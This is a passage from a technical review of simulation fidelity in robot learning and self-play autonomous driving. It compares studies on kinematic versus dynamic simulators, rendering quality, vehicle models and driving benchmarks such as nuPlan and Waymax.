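*Rethinking Sim2Real* (Truong, Rudolph and colleagues, 2022) made an early case for low-fidelity simulation. A robot had to walk through an unfamiliar building to a given point up to 30 m away. It had a depth camera and an estimate of its own position, but no map. Once per second, the policy chose the robot's forward, sideways and turning speeds.

The same network was trained at two levels of fidelity. In the kinematic version, the simulator doesn't model leg movement. It moves the robot's body directly to where the chosen speeds lead, or leaves it in place if it would hit something. In the dynamic version, a walking controller turns the speeds into joint torques 240 times per second, and a physics engine calculates how the feet push against the floor. Both versions used the same scans of real interiors, and every policy trained for three days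 on eight GPUs.

The study covered three four-legged robots (A1, AlienGo and Spot) and two simulators (Habitat and iGibson), with 1,100 test episodes for each policy. The dynamic policies mostly did worse than the kinematic ones, even in tests with simulated legs. Among the A1 policies trained in iGibson, the kinematic ones reached the goal in 62.1% of these tests and the dynamic ones in 24.2%. The tests used a better walking controller than the one used to train the dynamic policies, because the better controller would have been too slow for training. But with one exception, the kinematic policies also did better when the tests used the training controller.

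Truong and colleagues then ran the policies on a real Spot in a furnished office lobby. Each kind of training produced three policies, and the robot walked five routes with each policy. A "near-contact" means the robot came within 20 cm of an obstacle. Spot's built-in collision avoidance stayed on and intervened at 10 cm.

| Training | Success in a simulated copy of the lobby | Success in the real lobby | Near-contacts per run |
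|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic, Habitat | 60% | 40% | 41.2 |
| Dynamic, iGibson | 20% | 67% | 12.9 |
| Kinematic, Habitat | 93% | 100% | 3.1 |

Near-contact counts measure danger, but they exaggerate the difference because the dynamic policies often got stuck beside obstacles and so issued many more commands per run. The three rows have 0.38, 0.17 and 0.12 near-contacts per command. Even 15 successes in 15 runs are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 18% (at 95% confidence).

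Truong and colleagues give two reasons for the result. First, kinematic simulation is faster. In a longer comparison, the kinematic policies trained for 500 million steps in three days, while the dynamic ones trained for 50 million in seven. Second, the dynamic policies had adapted to inaccurate details of the simulated physics. When the A1 policies trained in dynamic Habitat were moved to dynamic iGibson, their success rate fell from 49.8% to 22.3%, although both simulators use the same physics engine. The kinematic policies lost little when they changed simulators. On the real Spot, the dynamic policies also commanded low speeds, presumably because walking fast was unstable in simulation, although the real robot can walk fast.

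The experiment can't show which reason mattered more, since no kinematic policy trained for only 50 million steps. Truong and colleagues argue that computing time is the real constraint, so a comparison at equal time is the fair one. The speed advantage may have shrunk since 2022 because detailed simulators have become much faster, but faster hardware doesn't correct wrong physics.

They also made the kinematic simulator slightly more realistic by adding random errors to the robot's speed during training. To set the size of these errors, they gave the real Spot 6,000 random speed commands in an empty room and measured how far its actual speed was from each command. Path efficiency, where 100 means the shortest possible path, rose from 82.7 to as much as 88.8, and near-contacts fell slightly. For this task, a small amount of data about how the robot follows commands was more useful than a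 simulation of its legs.

All of this relies on the walking controller that Boston Dynamics supplies with Spot. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that a robot can't learn to walk or handle objects with its fingers in a kinematic simulator, and that such tasks still need high-fidelity simulation.

### When the policy has to control the contact itself

Robot soccer gave the opposite result. *Reinforcement Learning Within the Classical Robotics Stack* (Labiosa, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the software of a team of NAO humanoids that won a division of the 2024 RoboCup competition. The researchers trained policies in two simulators. AbstractSim treats each robot as a moving rectangle and moves the ball by simple kinematics. SimRobot simulates the whole body with a physics engine, but is so slow that training one robot on the full field would take weeks.

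For the comparison, they trained a policy for situations close to the opponent's goal in each simulator until it stopped improving. The attacker started with the ball and had a minute to score, against either a goalkeeper alone or a goalkeeper and a defender. They tested both policies on real robots and in SimRobot:

| Opponents | Trained in | Goals, real robots | Goals, SimRobot |
|---|---|---|---|
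| Goalkeeper | AbstractSim | 7 of 10 | 77 of 100 |
| Goalkeeper | SimRobot | 9 of 10 | 62 of 100 |
| Goalkeeper and defender | AbstractSim | 4 of 10 | 62 of 100 |
| Goalkeeper and defender | SimRobot | 9 of 10 | 60 of 100 |

Each row covers only ten trials. Across both set-ups, the SimRobot policy scored in 18 of 20 real attempts and the AbstractSim policy in 11 of 20. A difference this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time, so the SimRobot policy's advantage is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

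A likely explanation is that scoring near the goal depends on how the feet touch the ball. In SimRobot, the policy learned to bump the ball towards the goal with small sideways steps, which worked better than kicking. AbstractSim has no feet, so a policy trained there can't learn what a bump does. But this can't fully explain the result, because the AbstractSim policy did at least as well in SimRobot as the policy trained there. It must have relied on something that holds in both simulators but not on the real robots, and Labiosa and colleagues don't identify it. A team that chose between the two policies by their SimRobot scores would have picked the one that did worse on the real robots.

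The same team used AbstractSim for its other three policies, including the midfield policy, which chooses only the angle of the kick. An existing skill then walks the robot to the ball and kicks it. In another test with real robots, the full set of policies scored in 6 of 10 attempts, but in none of 10 without the midfield policy. AbstractSim doesn't model feet, but it was good enough for this policy because engineers had already worked out how the foot should meet the ball when they built the walk-and-kick skill.

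Leaving the details to such a skill also limits what the policy can do. Labiosa and colleagues tested a robot dribbling around an opponent. It succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts when the policy set its speed from moment to moment, but in only 1 of 10 when the policy chose points for it to walk to. A design that needs less fidelity may therefore be unable to do the task well.

### Prediction error and the limits of grip

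In driving, researchers can vary the dynamics alone. *Dynamics Distillation for Efficient and Transferable Control Learning* (Gu, Chitta and colleagues, 2026) presents Sim2Sim2Sim, a method that fits a model to a detailed simulator, trains a policy on the model, and tests the policy back in the detailed simulator. The policy must follow a planned path. Ten times per second, it receives the next ten points of the path and the car's motion, and sets the steering and the throttle or brake.

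The detailed simulator was BeamNG.tech, in which a person drove for eight hours, half of them on dry asphalt and half on roads with patches of ice. Gu and colleagues fitted three kinds of model to these recordings:

- a kinematic bicycle, with small networks that convert pedal and steering commands into acceleration and steering rate,
- a physics-constrained model, which is a dynamic bicycle with Pacejka tyres whose parameters a network estimates within plausible limits,
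- a transformer, a neural network that predicts the next motion from recent motion and commands without any built-in physics.

Each model then replaced the vehicle dynamics in GPUDrive, a fast simulator that uses recorded traffic scenes. Training for 150 million steps took about seven hours. BeamNG runs at about two steps per second, so the same number of steps would take more than two years. The recordings contain about 293,000 samples, or about one for every 500 training steps.

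The first test on the target system was a lap of a 2.8 km race track in BeamNG on dry asphalt:

| Model used for training | Prediction error after one step | Prediction error after 1 s | Average distance from the path | Average change in steering per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinematic bicycle | 0.035 m | 0.537 m | 0.09 m | 0.018 |
| Physics-constrained | 0.010 m | 0.334 m | 0.09 m | 0.007 |
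| Transformer | 0.007 m | 0.206 m | 0.09 m | 0.034 |

The bicycle model's one-step error was five times the transformer's, but both policies completed every lap and stayed equally close to the path. The most accurate model produced the jerkiest steering, measured by the change per step on a scale from −1 to 1.

The bicycle model was probably good enough for two reasons. The policy observes the car's actual motion and corrects it every tenth of a second, so most of the error that would build up over a one-second prediction never occurs. The planned path also came from a fast lap recorded on the real track, so it stayed within the limits of grip. A kinematic bicycle model never skids, so a policy that has to choose its own cornering speed would get no sign that it was going too fast.

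The results also depended on what the policy could observe. In the results above, it received the car's forward speed, sideways speed and rate of turning. When it received only the overall speed, it could no longer tell driving forwards from sliding sideways. The average distance from the path rose to 0.26 m with the bicycle model and 0.50 m with the transformer, but only to 0.10 m with the physics-constrained model. So better sensors can make up for a worse model, at least on a dry road.

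Gu and colleagues then put seven patches of ice on the track and measured how much of the lap the car completed before it spun:

| Model used for training | Trained on asphalt only | Trained on asphalt and ice |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-constrained, with a learned correction for each surface | 40% | 83% |
| Transformer, with the surface as an input | 19% | 59% |

Without the learned correction, the physics-constrained model trained on asphalt reached 30%, so tyre equations alone were not enough. Including ice in training at least doubled the distance for both models. The results varied a lot, with standard deviations of 13 to 26 percentage points over ten runs. Gu and colleagues didn't test the kinematic bicycle on ice, where its inability to represent skids should matter most, so its good result on dry asphalt can't be extended to slippery roads.

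Tests inside the learned models gave the opposite ranking. The policy trained with the transformer succeeded in 39% of turning scenes that became icy after three seconds, compared with 19.5% for the policy trained with the physics-constrained model. These figures are hard to compare because a policy can score well if its model makes ice too easy to drive on.

Prediction accuracy didn't determine which policy was best. One possible reason is that Gu and colleagues measured accuracy on recordings of a human driver on dry asphalt, while the policies visited other states. They also suggest that training can exploit small errors in a flexible model such as the transformer, and that physical equations leave less room for such errors. The jerky steering fits this explanation, but they didn't test it. One way would have been to collect new data with the trained policy and correct the model.

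Another result also suggests that policies pick up a model's errors. Gu and colleagues gave some policies the true surface, asphalt or ice, as an extra input. This reduced the distance on the icy track from 83% to 29% with the physics-constrained model, and from 59% to 53% with the transformer. They explain that a policy that receives the label learns how the *model* behaves on ice, whereas a policy without it has to react to the car's actual sliding.

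As in the racing experiments at Silverstone, the driving data came from the target system itself. Collecting this data with a real car would mean driving it on ice, which is risky.

### Realistic images against realistic physics

None of these policies used colour images. In *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied robot arms that did, and found that the quality of the images mattered more than the physics. They trained a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that turns a camera image and a written instruction into arm movements. The model learned each of five tasks from 100 simulated demonstrations and then had to perform the tasks on a real robot.

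They lowered the quality of the rendering in two stages, first with fewer light samples per pixel and then without ray tracing, which simulates the paths of light. Separately, they distorted the physics to an extreme degree. They cut gravity from 9.81 to 0.05 m/s² and friction from 0.5 to 0.001, and made objects bounce. Each success rate comes from 260 real trials, or 520 for the cup:

| Task | Full fidelity | Reduced ray tracing | No ray tracing | Distorted physics |
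|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a bell | 50% | 46% | 13% | 40% |
| Place a cup on a coaster | 41% | 23% | 15% | 36% |
| Hit a block with a hammer | 12% | 8% | 0% | 3% |
| Stack two bowls | 63% | 55% | 42% | 59% |
| Pick up two bottles | 24% | 19% | 6% | 12% |
| Average | 38% | 30% | 15% | 30% |

Jin and colleagues conclude that photorealism matters more than physical realism but adds little beyond the medium level. The averages support the first conclusion better than the second. Going from medium to full rendering raised success by about 8 percentage points, as much as restoring normal gravity and friction did. Almost half of that gain came from the cup task.

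The effect of distorted physics also varied by task. It removed about three quarters of the successes with the hammer and half of those with the bottles, but only 6% of those with the bowls. The need to grasp an object doesn't explain this pattern by itself, because cups and bowls also have to be lifted and those tasks suffered little. A hammer also has to stay in the grip while it strikes something, so it makes sense that friction and weight matter there.

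These policies learned useful behavior in a world almost without weight or friction by copying demonstrations. They never searched for high-reward actions, so they could not exploit the false physics. Reinforcement learning does search for such actions, and in the same simulator it might find ways of moving a nearly weightless hammer that would fail on a real one. Jin and colleagues also improved some policies with reinforcement learning, but only under normal physics. Their result is therefore weak evidence that safe reinforcement learning can work without realistic contact physics.

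Variation in the scenes mattered even more than the rendering. All the policies in the results table trained with varied table heights, camera positions, lighting, backgrounds and distracting objects. Without this variation, the average success rate was 7%, apparently with full-fidelity images. This was less than half the rate achieved with variation and the renderer that needed the least compute. Varying only the table height, by up to 3 cm, raised the average to 27%.

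### Images that change in the right way

A policy that steers by images needs a simulator that reproduces how the images change as it moves, as well as how each one looks. Qian, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Relevant Feature-Dynamics Fidelity*, studied a robot arm that moves an ultrasound probe over an artificial abdomen until the image shows a chosen cross-section. The policy moves the probe based only on the ultrasound images. If moving the probe changes the images differently in simulation than in reality, the policy learns the wrong correction.

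Qian and colleagues analyse this with a bound similar to the rollout bound. Suppose that in simulation each step multiplies the probe's error by at most $\rho<1$. On the real robot, the factor and the error that may remain are

$$\rho_{\text{real}}=\rho+C K_p L,\qquad \text{remaining error}\le\frac{C d_0+B}{1-\rho_{\text{real}}}\quad\text{if }\rho_{\text{real}}<1.$$

$L$ is the rate at which the mismatch between simulated and real image changes grows with the size of the probe's movement. $K_p$ relates the size of the movement to the remaining error, and $C$ is how strongly a mismatch affects the next position. $d_0$ is the mismatch when the probe is stationary, and $B$ covers other errors, such as a constant difference in appearance.

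For example, suppose $\rho=0.9$ and $Cd_0+B=0.1$ mm. If $CK_pL=0.05$, the real factor is 0.95 and the probe ends up within 2 mm of its target. If $CK_pL=0.15$, the factor is 1.05 and the error may grow at every step. A wrong response to movement can therefore make the probe move away from its target, whereas a constant difference in appearance only makes it stop slightly off target.

To test this, Qian and colleagues built a simulator from a table of real ultrasound images, each stored with the position where the probe had recorded it. They then falsified the table by returning the image from a nearby position instead. The images stayed real, and only their relation to the probe's position changed. For each average displacement, they trained a policy and ran it 100 times in the simulator and 100 times on the robot:

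| Average displacement | Successes in the simulator | Successes on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 mm | 100 | 100 |
| 3.5 mm | 100 | 89 |
| 5 mm | 100 | 69 |
| 7.5 mm | 94 | 35 |
| 10 mm | 78 | 11 |

This is the cleanest comparison in the group because the standard measure of image quality hardly changed. At 5 mm, the simulation results showed no problem, although almost a third of the real runs failed.

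Qian and colleagues' full simulator maps the organs in the probe's imaging plane, converts the map into a structural representation shared with real ultrasound images, and renders an image from that. When they removed the shared representation, successes on the robot fell from 98 to 5 in 100, although image quality barely changed and the policy still succeeded every time in simulation. One of the image generators from other groups had the best image quality of all, but the policy trained with it had 92 successes in simulation and none on the robot.

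They also estimated $L$ from recorded image changes. Within each experiment, higher estimates usually went with fewer real successes, but the estimates can't be compared across experiments. In the experiment with the image table, an estimate of 21 went with 35 successes in 100. When they distorted the anatomy in the full simulator, an estimate of 133 went with 100 successes in 100. An engineer therefore can't set a pass mark based on this estimate alone.

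With the full simulator, the policy reached four different cross-sections in 390 of 400 real runs. All ten failed runs exceeded the time limit, and the probe never left its permitted range. That is reassuring about safety, but the test used an artificial abdomen, which doesn't breathe or feel pain.

### Which features of the task matter

Differences in what the policies control directly explain some of the disagreement between these studies. The navigation policy on Spot chooses a walking speed, and the midfield policy in soccer chooses an angle. In both cases, a well-tested controller turns the choice into forces and corrects small errors, so the simulator doesn't have to model those forces. The soccer policy used near the goal controls the robot's movement while its feet push the ball, and the driving policy controls the pedals and steering. These policies rely less on a separate controller,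 so errors in the simulated physics affect them more.

Contact requires a detailed simulator when the policy has to use it to achieve something, such as nudging a ball or swinging a hammer. Frequent contact alone doesn't require one, as Spot's feet strike the floor at every step and the ultrasound probe presses on the abdomen all the time. A separate force controller regulates the probe's pressure, and the image policy worked at very different force settings, succeeding 94 times in 100 at 5 newtons and 98 at 15.

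Grip matters in a similar way. Feedback corrects most of a simple model's errors while the tyres grip, but once they slide, the same steering command can have a very different effect, so a policy needs training on sliding too.

A low-level controller can't compensate for misleading images, because it acts only after the policy has interpreted them. Simplifying the simulated motion may have worked for Spot partly because its depth camera records shapes but not colours or lighting. Truong and colleagues simplified the robot's motion but relied on detailed scans of real rooms to keep the geometry of its surroundings, so their result doesn't show that a simulator can be crude in every respect.

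Relying on a low-level controller limits what a policy can learn about safety in simulation. Spot can't slip or fall over in a kinematic simulator, so a cost for falling would always be zero and the policy would learn nothing from it. If some commands can make the real controller fail, such as a fast turn on a wet floor, the engineer has to forbid them separately or add those failures to the simulator.

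## What a lighter simulator gains in variety of scenes

Simplified motion worked for Spot, and driving researchers have taken the idea much further. Their simulators compute each vehicle's motion with a few equations and render no images. The researchers use the computing time this saves to simulate more roads, traffic and unusual situations.

A lighter simulator represents the world as a list of objects. A car is a rectangle with a position, a heading and a speed; a lane is a row of points; and a traffic light is a line across the lane that changes colour. The policy receives these values directly, as if its perception were free of errors.

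### What a cheap step buys

Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026), in *TerraZero*, put the speed of photorealistic simulators such as CARLA at tens of frames per second. Object-level simulators count in agent steps, where one agent step moves one road user forward by one time step:

| Simulator | Speed during training | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA | tens of frames per second | not stated |
| GPUDrive | 200,000 to 500,000 agent steps per second | varies |
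| Gigaflow | 1.2 million agent steps per second | eight GPUs |
| TerraZero | 1.3 million agent steps per second | one server GPU |
| TerraZero | 2.8 million agent steps per second | eight GPUs |

The GPUDrive figures come from *GPUDrive* (2024). The Gigaflow figure is converted from the 4.4 billion steps per hour that its developers report. We can't use these figures to rank the fast simulators, because reported speeds differ between papers. Wu and colleagues list Gigaflow at only 530,000 steps per second, and they measured 22,000 for GPUDrive in their own set-up on a server GPU. These differences hardly affect the much larger gap to CARLA. A full Gigaflow training run of over a trillion steps takes less than ten days, but it would take about a thousand years at 30 steps per second.

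Training a policy on more scenes reduces the training time needed per scene. In GPUDrive, whose scenes come from recordings by the company Waymo, learning to solve 32 scenes took about two minutes per scene, but learning 1,024 took only about 15 seconds per scene, presumably because much of what works in one scene also works in others.

### How self-play driving works

A fast simulator still needs other drivers. Recorded traffic doesn't react when the policy does something new, and hand-written drivers all behave alike. In self-play, the method behind the strongest Go and chess programs, the policy trains against copies of itself. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, applied it to driving at Apple, using a simulator they call Gigaflow. Training repeats these steps in 38,400 simulated worlds at once:

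1. The simulator picks one of eight synthetic maps, which have 136 km of lanes between them, and randomly stretches, skews or mirrors it.
2. It places up to 150 road users at random positions on the road and gives each a series of waypoints to reach.
3. It draws a random size, random driving characteristics and random reward weights for each road user. The reward favours reaching waypoints and keeping to the lane, and penalises collisions, running red lights and harsh movements. A red light may therefore cost one driver a lot and another almost nothing.
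4. A single neural network with six million parameters chooses the actions of every car, truck, cyclist and pedestrian. For each of them, it receives that road user's own reward weights, plus the positions and speeds of others nearby. It doesn't receive the others' goals or weights.
5. The learning algorithm updates the network from everybody's experience. It discards up to 80% of the samples, mostly routine driving in which the choice of action made little difference.

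Hiding the other drivers' weights makes the policy more robust. The policy can't count on an approaching car to stop at a red light, because some cars in training don't, and a few drive against the traffic. Near misses, traffic jams and blocked junctions then arise without anyone scripting them.

Gigaflow uses no recordings of human driving. People supply only the maps, the list of reward terms and the rules of motion. Gigaflow also has no cost limit, so nothing limits accidents during training. Collisions only reduce the reward, by an amount that varies from driver to driver.

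### Three million kilometres among copies

After training, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues let the policy drive in traffic made up of copies of itself. On average, a car travelled more than 3 million km between incidents, or 17.5 years of continuous driving. For comparison, they cite about 829,000 km per police-reported crash for human drivers in the United States, and 24,800 km per crash for ride-hailing drivers in San Francisco.

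The comparison makes the policy look better than it should. For this test, every driver's reward weights were set to favour safety, the random disturbances were reduced and the policy could act more often. All the other cars therefore drove cautiously and in a way the policy knew well, and no sensor ever missed anything. The figure shows that such traffic can run for a very long time without breaking down, which is useful in a traffic simulator, but it doesn't predict how often the policy would crash among people.

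Tests with unfamiliar traffic are more informative. The same policy drove in CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax without retraining. nuPlan and Waymax start from recorded real-world scenes, then use simple rules to control the other vehicles. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report that the policy beat the best earlier method on each of the three benchmarks, even though each of those methods had been trained or designed for the benchmark in question. On nuPlan, the policy scored 93.8 out of 100, compared with 92.1 for PDM-Closed, a strong rule-based planner.

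In Waymax the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. Each scenario covers less than 100 m, so this is at least one collision per 24 km. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined all 187 and judged that the policy could have avoided only five. In the others, a rule-based driver swerved into the policy's car or the scenario began with a collision already under way. The five avoidable collisions alone amount to at least one per 880 km. These scenes contain more interaction than ordinary driving, which explains part of the difference from 3 million km, but the behaviour of the other drivers clearly matters a great deal too.

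### Unfamiliar cities and rare scenes

Gigaflow's traffic has no roadworks, crashed cars or people running across the road between junctions. TerraZero, by Wu and colleagues at the company Applied Intuition, adds them. It takes only the road layout from recorded data and fills it with randomly placed traffic. In addition to the agents controlled by copies of the policy, scripted generators produce parked vehicles, crash sites, rows of traffic cones with workers beside them, debris and jaywalking pedestrians. Traffic lights change independently of one another at random times.

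A single TerraZero policy scored 94.2 on the nuPlan benchmark, slightly ahead of Gigaflow. On InterPlan, which modifies nuPlan scenes to include construction sites, accidents and jaywalkers, the TerraZero policy scored 70.9, compared with 63.7 for the best earlier method. PDM-Closed, which was close behind TerraZero on the ordinary nuPlan scenes, scored 42 on InterPlan.

The InterPlan result is good evidence that practising rare scenes helps. It is weaker evidence that this practice helps with dangers nobody thought to generate, because, as Wu and colleagues point out, the generators produce many of the same kinds of scene that InterPlan tests. On a larger set of 335 InterPlan scenarios, the policy scored 95.5 out of 100 for avoiding at-fault collisions, so it apparently still causes a collision in roughly one scenario in twenty.

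To test transfer to unfamiliar places, Wu and colleagues trained five policies, each on a different set of maps: Waymo, all of nuPlan, nuPlan's US cities, Las Vegas alone, and five synthetic towns from CARLA. They tested each policy on Waymo's maps and on four nuPlan cities, scoring from 0 to 1 how closely simulated traffic resembled real traffic and how safe the policy was among recorded vehicles. Averaged over the five test locations, the policies scored between 0.720 and 0.731 for realism and between 0.722 and 0.740 for safety. Each combination of policy and location used only about 100 scenarios, so differences this small could be due to chance.

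A policy trained only on US cities got almost the same realism score in Singapore, where people drive on the left, as a policy also trained on Singapore's roads (0.747 and 0.748). The maps encode the legal direction of each lane, so the policy only had to follow the lanes.

Surprisingly, the policy trained on five synthetic towns did nearly as well as the one trained on hundreds of thousands of Waymo scenes. Wu and colleagues conclude that the policies generalize because of the random variation in traffic, vehicles and rewards. If so, a team doesn't need a huge collection of maps, as long as it can vary what happens on them. But the experiment changed only the places and kept the vehicle model each policy was trained with, so it didn't test whether the policies transfer to a car that handles differently.

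### A replication that fell short

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried to repeat Gigaflow's success with public software. They hope to drive a real car in Tartu, Estonia, and so trained on a detailed map of that city with 436 km of lanes. They trained two networks, a small one with a memory (Deep Sets) and a transformer:

| Test | Deep Sets | Transformer | Gigaflow |
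|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA Leaderboard routes, driving score | 30 | 29 | 93 |
| LAV routes in CARLA, driving score | 27 | 17 | 99 |
| Longest6 routes in CARLA, driving score | 18 | 23 | 92 |
| Waymax, scenarios with a collision | 4.32% | 2.20% | 0.43% |

The comparison is uneven because Sisask and colleagues' networks had a tenth of Gigaflow's parameters and trained on far less simulated driving. Their Deep Sets network trained on 630 years of it and their transformer on 57, while Gigaflow trained on about 9,500. Gigaflow had also trained on variants of CARLA's maps. Still, the failures they catalogued are the most useful part of the study, because many of them have causes that more training might not remove.

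The transformer sometimes ran red lights by driving around the stop line through the oncoming lane. It learned to do this in the training simulator, where the stop line crosses only the lanes that enter the junction and the penalty applies when a car touches the line while the light is red. This explained about 16% of the 110 red-light violations that Sisask and colleagues reviewed. In the rest, the car had crossed the line before the light turned red, which CARLA counts as a violation if the car has not yet fully entered the junction.

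The policies also ignored stop signs, which they had not been penalized for ignoring. The map doesn't distinguish stop signs from the much more common "give way" signs, so Sisask and colleagues treated them all as "give way". They hoped the policies would learn to yield in order to avoid collisions. In 63 test scenes, two cars approached a junction, one on the main road and one on a side road with a give-way line. No collisions occurred, but in 59% of the scenes the car on the main road gave way. When the researchers hid the line from the policy, the outcome changed in only one scene.

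Copies of one policy need a convention for who goes first, but any consistent one prevents collisions between them, even if human drivers don't use it. Such a convention becomes dangerous when the other driver is a person who expects to have priority.

Pedestrians posed a similar problem. At crosswalks, the policy stopped for 39% of waiting pedestrians. In 15% of the scenes where a pedestrian was already crossing, it drove in front of them. The training pedestrians followed fixed paths, and the policy received no reward for letting them go first.

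The cars also drove too close to the road edge. Of 56 failures in Waymax, 18% were collisions with the edge during normal driving, and in another 14% the rear of the car hit the edge as it turned away. In CARLA, the policies often took a wrong turn or got stuck. Distorting or populating a map doesn't produce every road shape, and Sisask and colleagues suspect that some tight turns in CARLA were unlike anything on the Tartu map.

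The transformer turned from the correct lane in 127 of 128 scenes, and in CARLA it collided with other vehicles about as often as Gigaflow did. Its driving scores in CARLA were low mostly because it broke traffic rules and didn't complete routes.

### From object lists to camera images

The policies above all receive exact positions, which a real car has to estimate from its sensors. Training directly on photorealistic images would be too slow for self-play. Two projects avoid this by training the policy to drive from exact positions first, and then from images.

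Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, use an intermediate world of simple shapes. Their simulator, Gigapixel, draws vehicles and pedestrians as boxes, lanes as flat strips and traffic lights as small spheres, as seen from the car. It runs at about 50,000 agent steps per second on one GPU. The method has three stages:

1. A teacher policy learns by self-play from object lists, as in Gigaflow, over 25 billion steps.
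2. A student network drives every vehicle using the simple drawings. In each situation the student gets into, the teacher shows the path it would take from there, and the student learns to copy it. This takes 150 million steps.
3. The researchers freeze the part of the student that plans the path. They retrain the part that interprets images on pairs of a real photograph and a drawing of the same moment, so that both produce the same internal features.

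Rowe and colleagues tested their policy in HUGSIM, which reconstructs real streets from photographs and lets the policy drive through them. It scored 38.5 out of 100, while the same network trained to imitate human drivers scored 35.7. In the hardest scenes, where other vehicles try to cause a crash, the policy scored 21.6 and the imitator 32.5. Rowe and colleagues explain that the imitator tended to drive fast and so escaped, while their policy yielded and got stuck. In collisions, the imitator's average speed was 5.3 m/s and their policy's was 2.0 m/s.

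The third stage was essential. In a simpler version of the student, the score fell from 33.2 to 18.5 when Rowe and colleagues stopped matching the internal features, and to 15.8 when they also let the planning part change. Levy and colleagues saw the same kind of collapse with their robot arm.

In *TerraTransfer*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) train a policy in TerraZero without using drawings, then teach an image network to produce the features that the policy normally computes from object lists. Self-play took 96 hours on 16 GPUs, and training the image network took 10 hours on 8, or about 5% of the total GPU time. They report that the policy matches or exceeds earlier camera-based methods on HUGSIM. The comparison is inexact because their policy outputs one action at a time instead of a path, and they had to redefine two components of the score.

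In training perception, collecting and labelling real driving data is a greater burden than computing time. Xiong and colleagues used 1.83 million real images, each labelled with the positions of the road and other vehicles. Neither method learns from the human driver's choices, but both need data recorded by cars on real streets, and people or software to label it. A simulated world made of boxes also has no debris, rain or glare, as Rowe and colleagues note. If the simulator has no counterpart for an object, the policy can't learn to react to it in the third stage.

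### Modelling the vehicle and its surroundings separately

Self-play simulators can be crude about the vehicle and rich in scenes because the two are largely separate. Let $x$ be the state of the policy's own vehicle and $z$ everything else, including other road users. The transition rule then splits into two factors,

$$P(x',z'\mid x,z,a)=f(x'\mid x,a)\;g(z'\mid x,z).$$

The vehicle model $f$ gives the car's response to steering, throttle and brakes. The scene model $g$ gives the movements of everyone else, who react to the car's position but not directly to its controls. An engineer can replace $f$ without changing $g$, as Gu and colleagues did when they put three different vehicle models into GPUDrive.

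TerraZero also uses different motion models for different types of road user. Pedestrians can turn on the spot, cars and cyclists follow a bicycle model, and the truck model also includes tyre forces. Gigaflow uses one bicycle model for all of them, which describes pedestrians poorly. *SHRED* (2026) also trains cars, cyclists and pedestrians together, with separate dynamics, rewards and goals for each.

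The split also shows what a vehicle model can't do. In total variation distance, the two factors' errors add up at worst:

$$\epsilon\le\epsilon_f+\epsilon_g.$$

Even with a perfect vehicle model, $\epsilon_g$ remains. Suppose a pedestrian runs into the road in front of the car with a probability of 1 in 10,000 per step, and the scene model omits this. In the earlier example, where a collision costs 1 and ends the run, this omission alone can add 0.0099 to the true cost, almost the whole limit of 0.01.

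The separation is not perfect, because ice belongs to the surroundings but changes how the car responds, so $f$ needs the road surface as an input. And although the simulator's parts are interchangeable, a policy trained with one vehicle model may not work with another. Sisask and colleagues' first policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA because they steered too much or too little. The team fixed this by multiplying each car's steering and acceleration commands during training by random factors between 0.9 and 1.1 that the policy could not see. Early policies also took bends at impossible speeds until the team added a limit on tyre grip.

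These corrections take very little computing time, which is encouraging for anyone with only a rough vehicle model. But they worked because the researchers had noticed the right errors. Another way to depend less on $f$ is to have the policy output a path, as Rowe and colleagues do, and use a conventional controller for the steering. Spot's policy similarly relied on a conventional controller for walking.

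### Does less simulator mean more generality?

The argument for light simulators is that a policy trained on more situations will handle more of them. Gigaflow's results on three unfamiliar benchmarks support this argument, as does TerraZero's transfer between cities. The racing experiments at Silverstone also support it, because much of the bicycle model's benefit there came from practice on the track's geometry.

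Training with a slower simulator can also produce a good score. *CaRL* (2025) reports 93.1 on nuPlan after a billion training samples, a thousandth of what Gigaflow used to reach 93.8. Total compute was similar because Gigaflow simulates each step much faster. The extra driving therefore added little to the score on this benchmark, although Gigaflow was at a disadvantage because it never trained on nuPlan data.

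Varied scene layouts also don't guarantee variety in how people behave. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) warns that self-play policies often overfit to the behaviour of the one model that drives all the traffic. *SPACeR* (2025) describes these policies' divergence from human driving as one of the main obstacles to using them on real roads, so it adds a reward for behaving like a model trained on recorded traffic.

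Wu and colleagues compared the realism of the two approaches on Waymo's recordings. For vehicles, TerraZero scored 0.740 without human data and SPACeR scored 0.741. For pedestrians and cyclists, TerraZero scored 0.688 and SPACeR 0.729. Lanes and traffic rules make much of a driver's behavior predictable, but they help little in predicting where a pedestrian will step next. Recordings of people appear to be hardest to replace for pedestrians and cyclists, who are also the most easily injured road users.

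Simulation benchmarks can't establish how general these policies are. On nuPlan, replaying the human driver's recorded trajectory scores 82, compared with 94 for TerraZero. The replay scores lower because the car can't respond when the simulated traffic departs from the recording, so it hits vehicles that weren't there during the original drive. A score above the human's therefore doesn't mean that a policy drives better than a person.

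Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say they worked only in simulation and that claims about real roads would be premature. Wu and colleagues have not yet tested their policies on physical vehicles, and they expect that random variation alone won't solve the problems posed by tyre friction, suspension and aerodynamics. Sisask and colleagues consider their collision rates too high for the streets of Tartu.

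## Training for the case that the prior model is wrong

A car that brakes as hard as its tyres allow needs $v^2/(2\mu g)$ metres to stop, where $v$ is its speed and $\mu$ is the road's friction coefficient. From 20 m/s, that is 25.5 m if $\mu=0.8$ and 68 m if $\mu=0.3$. Suppose the prior model assumes 0.8, and a policy trained on it starts braking 26 m before an obstacle. The car stops half a metre short of the obstacle in the model, but on a road where $\mu=0.3$ it hits the obstacle at about 15.7 m/s.

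An engineer who is unsure about the friction could train the policy for every value from 0.5 to 0.8. The policy then has to brake 41 m before the obstacle, so it loses a little time on a dry road. If the real value is 0.3, the car still hits the obstacle at about 12.6 m/s. Training for a range of models makes this crash less severe but doesn't prevent it, because the range doesn't include the real friction value.

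### Four sources of error

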